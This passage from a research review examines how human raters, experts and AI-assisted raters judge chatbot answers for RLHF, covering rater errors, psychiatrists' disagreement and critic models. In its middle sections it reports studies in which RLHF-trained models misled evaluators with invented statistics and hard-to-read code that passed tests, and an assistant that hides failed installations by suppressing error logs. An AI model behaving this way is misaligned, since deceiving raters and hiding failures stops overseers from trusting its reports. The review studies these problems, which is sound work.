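The proof also assumes that the person's values stay the same (whether information changes them is a separate question) and that the person expects to handle the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. The prisoner therefore has no reason to look at the evidence. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even when the evidence is too vague to put into words, provided the person regards the coming change of belief as genuine learning. So the guarantee depends on the person's trust in the process,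 and a rater who expected an assistant to talk them into things would not have it.

Ahmed and Salow found a stranger exception. In their example, a clock has 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which you can see only well enough to narrow its position to the true one and the two beside it. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the glance makes "even" more likely, although the hand is at an odd number. A glance misleads in the same way at every position. If you could bet 60 cents to win a dollar on odd or even, you would do better not to look, because a glance always makes the losing bet seem more likely to win. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers may dispute this description of what a glance tells you. Still, the example shows that accurate evidence can point the wrong way on a particular question.

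Schwarz's other counterexamples mostly involve a predictor or psychologist who has guessed the chooser's behaviour and arranged the prizes to match. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the general condition that a person's actions must not change how likely the different states of the world are, and notes that this can fail when people are playing against one another. Raters comparing two finished answers about a supplement do not face this problem. Their serious risks are putting too much effort into getting the evidence and giving it the wrong weight.

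### Errors that ordinary raters miss

The theorem would matter little in practice if ordinary raters already caught most factual errors. The crowd workers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed many, although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. These are the shares of answers that the workers and the three researchers marked as containing a factual error:

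| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Each style had only about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the two columns is too big to explain that way. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

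Two other results from the same experiments suggest why the workers missed so much. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, the workers rated it as less factual, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of the answer apparently affected their judgment of its factuality. When other workers gave answers a single score for quality, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did.

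Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, such as Llama 2, and Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments used two models of seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so both studies are dated. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after the models were trained with RLHF, up from 29.6% before. When the reward model was trained on general preference data, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about a passage, up from 46.7%. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

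The evaluators' comments helped explain the result. On the passages, the trained model invented statistics or quoted selectively, and its arguments were consistent, while the untrained model often contradicted itself. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs in roughly this way. A check that gives good evidence about ordinary programs can give poor evidence about programs from a model trained to pass similar checks.

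These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't question the general point that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Wen has defended the setup as realistic, according to a critical commenter on a forum version of the review.

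The dispute is mainly about what RLHF did to the models, and has less bearing on how people judged the answers. Even when evaluators were paid more for correct judgments, they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers from a model that had not been through RLHF. The safest reading of the experiments is that people working to a time limit miss many errors. It is uncertain whether ordinary RLHF makes them miss many more.

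More recent work has found ordinary raters making the opposite mistake, marking correct text as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions behind them and marked the passages that contained errors. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked a claim as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the source text. So a developer can't repair naive verdicts with a fixed correction that assumes raters are always too lenient.

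### Raters who see only part of the work

In these experiments the raters could in principle have found the errors. But an AI system that acts on a computer can do things that never appear on the rater's screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. Its main example is an assistant that installs software while a person judges it by reading a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

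For example, a rater might value an untouched computer at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error at −9. A log with no mention of the software could mean that the assistant hid a failure, to which the rater gives probability $p$, or that it never tried to install the software. The rater therefore values that log at $-9p$ and prefers it to a visible error whenever $p$ is below 5/9, or about 56%. Training on those choices will teach the assistant to hide its errors, so each failure will actually be worth −9 to the rater instead of −5. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where their theory predicted.

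They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a system looks better by making people overestimate it. Its counterpart is overjustification, where a system gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. If raters are too suspicious of a silent log, the assistant learns to print pages of detail that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. They proved that if the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't truly the best, it must involve at least one of these two faults when compared with the truly best behaviour. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

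Collecting more ratings of the same kind may not help, even if a developer knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log and has unlimited comparisons. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed the error messages, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two cases. The same ratings could come from raters who love success with suppressed errors or from raters who dislike it. In the example with the overlong log, however, the ratings contain enough information to recover what the rater values. Lang and colleagues tested four small settings and found that a method that accounted for the raters' limited view learned the best behaviour in three of them, one by luck, while standard RLHF learned it in none.

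This is a stronger argument for informed verdicts than the evidence about careless raters, because here the naive raters never had the information. A rater who learns that the installation failed, and then rejects the log that left out the failure, has corrected a mistake about what happened. But Lang and colleagues assume that the rater has one fixed set of values, so in their model a rater who sees everything is right by definition.

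Liang and colleagues make the same assumption in a proof that accompanies their shopping experiments. They show that as raters see more of the consequences of two AI systems' advice, the gap between their comparison of the systems and the true comparison shrinks exponentially. Ordinary RLHF is the case where raters see none of the consequences. The proof is a reason to expect better ratings after an outcome when the outcome is something the buyer wanted all along, such as a screen with the right resolution.

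### Raters who misjudge the machine

A rater can see everything a system did and still be wrong about what it will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. In the recording the car handles the cliff road perfectly, so a rater who assumes it always drives like that will prefer the short road. If a car trained on that preference drives less well than the one in the recording, it will learn to take the cliff road and sometimes go over the edge, because the rater overestimated its driving ability.

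Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on the loss from a rater's mistake in a simple setting with noiseless ratings. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained system's expected score falls short of the best achievable by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss could be up to ten times the misjudgment.

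They also simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs, with simulated raters who held different beliefs about how often it moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average score of 7.92, and raters who thought it did so half the time produced 3.47. When it did move at random half the time, accurate raters produced −7.36, and raters who assumed it never did produced −8.45. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best score. The one exception was when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, where raters who wrongly assumed it never did produced 3.11 and accurate raters produced 1.47.

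To test whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying every rule and another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with a faster clip and a more cautious clip in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Among answers given with extreme confidence, people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the rule-following car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video.

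The experiment shows that beliefs about a machine can change a verdict, but it doesn't show which group gave the better verdicts. That depends on how safely the car drives. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current system's behaviour, and warn that a developer could use the same method to hide failures and steer the ratings. Somebody has to count how often the car crashes to tell whether the sample is representative.

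### Facts that don't depend on the raters

The same is true of the other clear corrections, including the supplement and the failed installation. The informed verdict is authoritative in these cases because it agrees with something a developer can check without asking any rater.

People can be very consistent when they have such a check. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to look for invented facts in the answers of 17 language models. Their agreement ran from 0.940 to 0.977, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an error in the verified answers would have misled both annotators in the same way. They also followed a shared rule of counting a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination. The rule is sensible, but nothing in the evidence requires it, and annotators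 following a different rule might have agreed just as closely on different labels.

An outside check also lets a developer grade the informed raters. In the example of 100 questions, someone who later established which combinations were dangerous could pick out the 12 wrong reversals and the 8 old errors that the reference had confirmed. Wen and colleagues checked programs by running tests, 34 per problem on average. For the passages, they used the majority choice of three to five people who had read without a time limit, so the "correct" answers were themselves informed verdicts. These answers are still a reasonable standard because anyone who doubts one can check the passage.

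## What biases do informed and expert raters bring?

Many answers concern matters that nobody can look up in a passage or a drug reference. For these, developers often ask experts and treat their verdict as correct. This assumes that experts agree with one another and that their knowledge improves their judgment of the answer. Knowledge prevents some errors, as in the supplement example, but it also causes errors that an uninformed rater could not make.

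### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree about chatbot answers to people with mental health problems. They wrote prompts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, ADHD and other conditions, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the imagined user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote them. One factor, "boundaries", was how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other answers.

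The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is the remaining variation, including cases where raters rank the answers differently. The ICC is 1 when scores vary only because the answers do, and near 0 when differences between answers explain almost none of the variation in scores. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

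| Factor | ICC of one psychiatrist's score | ICC of the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Across all factors, the figure for one psychiatrist was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variation came from the answers and the rest came from the psychiatrists or from error.

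Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations and answers about suicide and self-harm. On average, scores differed from the group's mean by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The differences between topics are modest, but it is worrying that agreement was among the weakest where a bad answer could lead to a death.

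Psychiatrist A also tended to score answers higher than psychiatrist C, giving a higher score in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13 on a five-point scale. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4, which is far too regular to be carelessness.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. A always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided harm. B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat and never try again. C stressed cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. Since a chatbot can't identify whom it is talking to, C wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI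 and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

### Which psychiatrist has the informed verdict?

If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, a developer can train on A's score, on C's, or on the average of 3, which neither psychiatrist would give. Hiring more psychiatrists makes the average steadier without making it anyone's view. For $k$ raters, the reliability of the average is

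$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises overall reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. Nine with the same mix of outlooks would take it past 0.75, which counts as excellent. But they would be reliably measuring the average of several clinical philosophies, and that average would change if the developer hired more people like psychiatrist C. For this reason, Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice.

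They also doubt that further discussion would help, because experts might conform, and because agreement would require one of them to abandon a clinical philosophy. That seems too strong for boundaries. A rubric that said whether an answer must include an explicit reminder would probably have removed much of the gap, just as a shared rule helped the annotators who marked invented facts to agree. But the rubric's author would then have decided the question for the psychiatrists. Evidence could also help, since C might relax the demand for reminders if they turned out to drive away people in crisis. Somebody would still have to decide whether protecting some users with a reminder justifies putting others off.

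RLHF usually asks raters to choose between two answers, so some disagreements in scoring don't matter. If rater A scored every answer two points higher than rater C did, they would still choose the same answer from every pair. The gaps between average scores therefore exaggerate the disagreement that would reach a reward model. The three outlooks would still lead to different choices whenever one answer was safer and the other warmer. Suppose two psychiatrists agree that the first answer is one unit warmer than the second and one unit less safe. One gives warmth a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 3, so $D = 1 - 3 = -2$ and she chooses the second answer. The other reverses the weights, so $D = 3 - 1 = 2$ and he chooses the first. Both know everything relevant about the two answers, so "the informed verdict" could mean either choice.

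Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are too few to show whether these outlooks are schools of thought in psychiatry or individual views. Each scored every answer only once, so some of the 73% may come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. The interviews came after the scoring, and people can make their past decisions sound more orderly than they were. The psychiatrists scored single replies to invented prompts, with no surrounding conversation. The ICC may also be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since small disagreements between raters can then outweigh the real differences between answers.

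Jafari and colleagues are also inconsistent about the two harm factors. They first describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret C's high harm scores as indicating more harm. If the first description is right, C thought the answers were less harmful than the other two judges did, which would contradict the paper's description of C as a consistently severe judge.

The researchers present their study as an existence proof and ask others to replicate it, but it does show that shared training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result from a very different field. Five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

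### How knowing the answer distorts judgment

Even an expert rating alone can make errors because of what they know. Psychologists and economists demonstrated several such errors long before people began rating chatbots.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investors' reports written at the start of that year. Other students received the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accurate guesses, so they should have ignored the actual figure, but they could not. Their guesses fell between the two:

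$$\text{guess} = w\,(\text{actual earnings}) + (1-w)\,(\text{uninformed prediction})$$

A person with $w = 0$ ignores the extra knowledge completely, and a person with $w = 1$ assumes that everybody has it. The tendency to assume that other people share one's knowledge is called the curse of knowledge. One of the reports mentioned that an acquisition had cut a company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Camerer and colleagues suggest that a student who knew this would see the remark as important and assume that the first group had too.

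Telling students the right answer after each guess didn't reduce the bias. It fell by about half when students traded assets that paid out according to the uninformed prediction, partly because the less biased students traded slightly more often. Raters usually judge alone, without a market to reduce their bias.

In the supplement example, suppose a pharmacist is choosing between two correct warnings. One says that the supplement can stop the drug from working. The other says only that it speeds up the enzyme that clears the drug. If 20% of users would understand the second warning, a pharmacist with $w = 0.5$ would guess that 60% would, and might prefer that warning because it is more precise. The same bias can mislead researchers who study the ratings. If they know that the reassuring answer is dangerous, they will overestimate how many naive raters could tell, and will be too ready to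 conclude that the raters preferred reassurance to the truth.

Knowing how a decision turned out biases raters in a different way, because they let the outcome affect their rating. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still gave higher ratings to the decisions that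 turned out well.

Students also judged simple gambles by their outcomes. When a man passed up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30, even though they knew that a fair roulette wheel had settled the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found larger effects than the original, even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

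Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes relevant, because a bad result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, had good reason to mark down a chatbot that had led them to the wrong product. The supplement example is different if harm is partly a matter of luck. Suppose 5 in every 100 people who combine the drug and the supplement are harmed. If a developer shows each rater what happened to one user who followed the dangerous answer, 95 in 100 raters will see a user who was fine. Outcome bias will then lead most of the better-informed raters to rate the dangerous answer more favorably.

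Knowing an outcome can also change how likely people think it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimated the chance of each of four endings. Some also read how the war had ended, but Fischhoff had divided the four endings among them, so most read a false one. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across four events, reading that something had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of about 11 points. Other students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates were still about 9 points too high.

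Attempts to repeat that second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 replication with 431 Brazilians, is one of the failures, and its researchers found only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons. (The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study, because a sentence that the atlas quotes from it is almost identical to one in the 2025 abstract.)

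If the effect is real, it would make raters unfair to careful answers. Suppose an answer reasonably estimates a one-in-five risk of an interaction from the available evidence and advises the user to ask a pharmacist first. A rater who has since read that the interaction does occur may feel that the danger was obvious all along and mark the answer down as complacent.

Learning the facts can improve people's estimates while distorting their memory of what they used to think. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß and colleagues found that people who learned the true values for some objects remembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. The same people also made better estimates for new objects.

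### A true label that made judgments worse

Raters can also misjudge an argument that is entirely in front of them because of something true they know about it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved Nepalese lives, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. Each participant saw one of four labels saying who had written the comments, or no label at all. These are the average ratings for the comments that contained a fallacy:

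| Label | Average rating for logic |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Ratings of the sound comments hardly differed between the groups. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only the label saying so was true. People who saw that label rated bad arguments almost a full point higher than people who knew nothing about who had written them. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, and they were just as confident as participants who saw the other labels.

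Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because participants relied on a label that deserved almost no weight when they could read the whole argument. The experiment covers only short comments, and fallacies were much more common than in ordinary reading, so the effect on ratings of chatbot answers may be smaller. Still, it shows that developers can't assume accurate information is harmless. Raters who are told that a pharmacist checked one of two answers have good reason to trust its facts, but they may also overrate its reasoning or clarity. (An AI assistant's suggested answer may similarly pull raters towards it, an effect called anchoring.) Developers can easily hide authorship, as Jafari and colleagues did with the names of the models.

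### Do experts choose for the user or for themselves?

The best way to find out whether experts and users want the same thing would be to show both groups the same pairs of AI answers. The closest studies come from medicine and mostly compare AI answers with answers from professionals. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers above those of health professionals for relevance and usefulness, while health professionals saw no significant difference. The two groups may still agree, since a real difference among the professionals could have been too small to detect. Some professionals may also have favoured work from their own profession.

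Robinson, Belzberg and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence large language model-generated responses*, found that patients preferred ChatGPT's and Google Gemini's answers about a skin surgery technique to those from the surgeons' professional body, though the comparison used only four questions. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, 64.9% of participants preferred the AI answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. Less educated participants rated the physicians higher for empathy and completeness than more educated participants did. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, describes a study in which college-educated patients were instead somewhat less likely to prefer the AI. Education seems to affect which answers people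 prefer, but not in a consistent direction.

These preferences matter for qualities such as clarity, where the user's own verdict is the one that counts, but they don't show that the AI answers were medically better. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated three AI answers to questions they had asked earlier. They were more satisfied with answers fitted to their level of expertise than with an answer not tailored to anyone. This supports the concern that a specialist's taste in explanations may not suit a beginner.

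Beginners' choices can also depend on the circumstances. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that four novices preferred longer answers fitted to their level when they had time to read. The paper suggests that novices may choose shorter answers when they are in a hurry, even if those are less informative. Four people are too few to establish much, but a developer who wants to know what beginners prefer has to decide which situation to ask about.

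The psychiatrists tried to judge on the user's behalf, as Railton's adviser would. B said a rater has to imagine who will receive the answer, adding, "But I might imagine a different person than you do." The curse of knowledge makes it likely that the imagined person will know too much. Camerer and colleagues paid people to guess what less informed people thought, which is almost the same task, and the money didn't remove the bias. It would be safer to show the two warnings to people who take the drug, then ask them what they plan to do.

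Lay raters are still worse than experts at judging facts. A user's satisfaction with the reassuring answer is not evidence that the combination is safe, and the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the factual errors in confident answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked each expert to write five questions about a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then to judge the answers, so that the judges would know what a complete answer required and would not settle for a superficial impression.

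Some expert verdicts also seem to rest mainly on facts that others can look up. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model agreed with human cybersecurity experts about which answer was better in 80% of cases, and in over 90% when it had reference documents that experts had selected. This is much higher than the 58% agreement among the experts who compared research reports, probably because the documents contained the answers to much of what was in dispute.

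So a developer could ask pharmacists whether a warning is true and ask users whether they understand it. But Jafari and colleagues' figures suggest that the division won't always be this clear. Their rubric defined correctness as conformity with clinical evidence, which experts could presumably look up, yet the psychiatrists agreed no better about correctness than about empathy (ICC 0.204 for both). The answers may have been too similar in accuracy for the ICC to show much agreement, or the psychiatrists may have read the clinical evidence differently.

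## Does AI assistance help raters judge, or move them toward the assistant's answer?

Experts are scarce and disagree with each other, so a developer who needs thousands of verdicts may instead give ordinary raters an AI assistant. The assistant can point out errors, look things up or suggest an answer. If this helps raters notice more, their verdicts will be better than their naive ones. But raters may adopt what the assistant tells them, in which case the developer has collected the assistant's verdicts instead of theirs.

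Anchoring, the pull toward an assistant's answer, makes a rater's verdict more accurate when that answer is correct. It becomes over-reliance when the assistant is wrong and the rater would have done better alone. Researchers can't detect over-reliance without knowing the right answer, so the clearest evidence comes from tasks with a known answer.

### Critics that find faults

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that it is easier to check a fault than to find one. A programmer might look for a bug all morning, then confirm it in a minute once a colleague points to the line. Similarly, people who can't fully evaluate an answer might still be able to evaluate a critique of it.

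The OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text was about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

People listed as many faults as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques that they could adopt with one click and edit. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults. Most of the faults they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

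Saunders and colleagues worried that people who see many critiques might accept some bad ones. Counting critiques can't separate valid critiques of poor summaries from misleading critiques of good ones, so some participants wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and recorded what it was. People with the model's help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. The summary writers also judged the other critiques, and accepted 71% of those from the assisted group and 73% of those from the unassisted group. The assisted group therefore found more flaws with almost no loss of critique quality.

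The effect on ratings is harder to interpret. When the model had written the summary, unassisted people found a fault in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted people found one in 78% of cases and gave an average of 4.9. They may have judged the summaries more accurately, or a list of criticisms may make any summary look worse. Most of the extra faults were minor, which gives some support to the second explanation. An equal drop for every answer wouldn't change which of two answers raters prefer, but the critiques could change it if they listed more faults for one kind of answer, such as long ones. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers but found that task harder to work with, so their results are about finding faults, not choosing between answers.

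*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a program was supposed to open only the files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's address began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass.

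CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors comparing the critiques preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones, so the researchers had to choose a balance. They also gave contractors a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

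OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of the research, acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a bug that the AI critic invented. A rater who correctly prefers program A may read about a flaw that A doesn't have and switch to program B, so the assistance introduces a new error. The announcement also says that OpenAI was starting to build similar critics into its RLHF rating process.

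### Ten ways of helping a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several kinds of help on one task, judging whether a sentence was accurate. People recruited online rated 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to users.

The assistant was another Gemini model, which the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

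The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual raters without help judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3%. Using the assistant's verdict when it was confident and the raters' majority vote otherwise gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

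The researchers then asked whether the assistant could improve people's judgments on those 280 hard sentences, on which the assistant had done worse than people. They used ten separate groups of raters, averaging about 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the information could be misleading.

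Only one kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement, and that was showing the search results and selected quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. It raised accuracy to 73.3%. The paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in others, and the lower figure fits the rest of its data. These are the results for three of the groups on the hard sentences:

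| Help shown | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | about 62% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 74% |

Jain and colleagues don't give the 45% or the agreement figures in this form, but they follow approximately from the numbers they do give.

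Raters who saw the verdict moved about 16 points toward the assistant's answer and gained only 2.5 points in accuracy, which could easily be chance. Raters who saw the quotations moved about 4 points toward the assistant's answer and gained 6 points in accuracy. As with the unreliable reference work, the help that moved raters most was not the most useful.

The table also suggests when each kind of help is worth giving. If the same rates held at other levels of assistant reliability, quotations would work best when the assistant was right less than about three-quarters of the time. Above that level, the assistant's own verdict would be more accurate than the rater's, with or without help. Showing the verdict to a rater would almost never be the best choice. The rates would certainly change on easier sentences, but the calculation shows that people are most useful where the assistant is unreliable,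 which is also where its verdict is most likely to mislead them.

Raters who saw the assistant's confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong, whether they saw it with only the verdict or with the verdict, reasoning and quotations. Raters who saw two opposing arguments didn't over-rely on the assistant, but the arguments didn't help them either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. The researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

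A bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either. In another test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

### Practice, and where the right answers came from

In a third round of experiments, quotations no longer made a significant difference. The raters came from the same pool but had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly better than less practised raters had done with the most useful help. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, did worse than unassisted raters, at 70.0%.

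Practice may also explain part of the study's best result. Combining the assistant's confident verdicts with the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unassisted raters. But the researchers had let people who had taken part before join the later experiment. With practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% when they worked unassisted and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve. Developers could also consider whether training raters would help as much as assisting them.

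All these accuracy figures depend on human labels. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the gold label. The researchers checked some of the labels and found them very accurate. Like the majority verdicts on Wen and colleagues' passages, these labels are informed verdicts that others can check, but they are probably least reliable on the hard sentences where the researchers looked for an effect. If a misleading web page fooled both the trained raters and the people who saw the assistant's quotations, their shared error would count as a success for the assistant.

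### Research after a first impression

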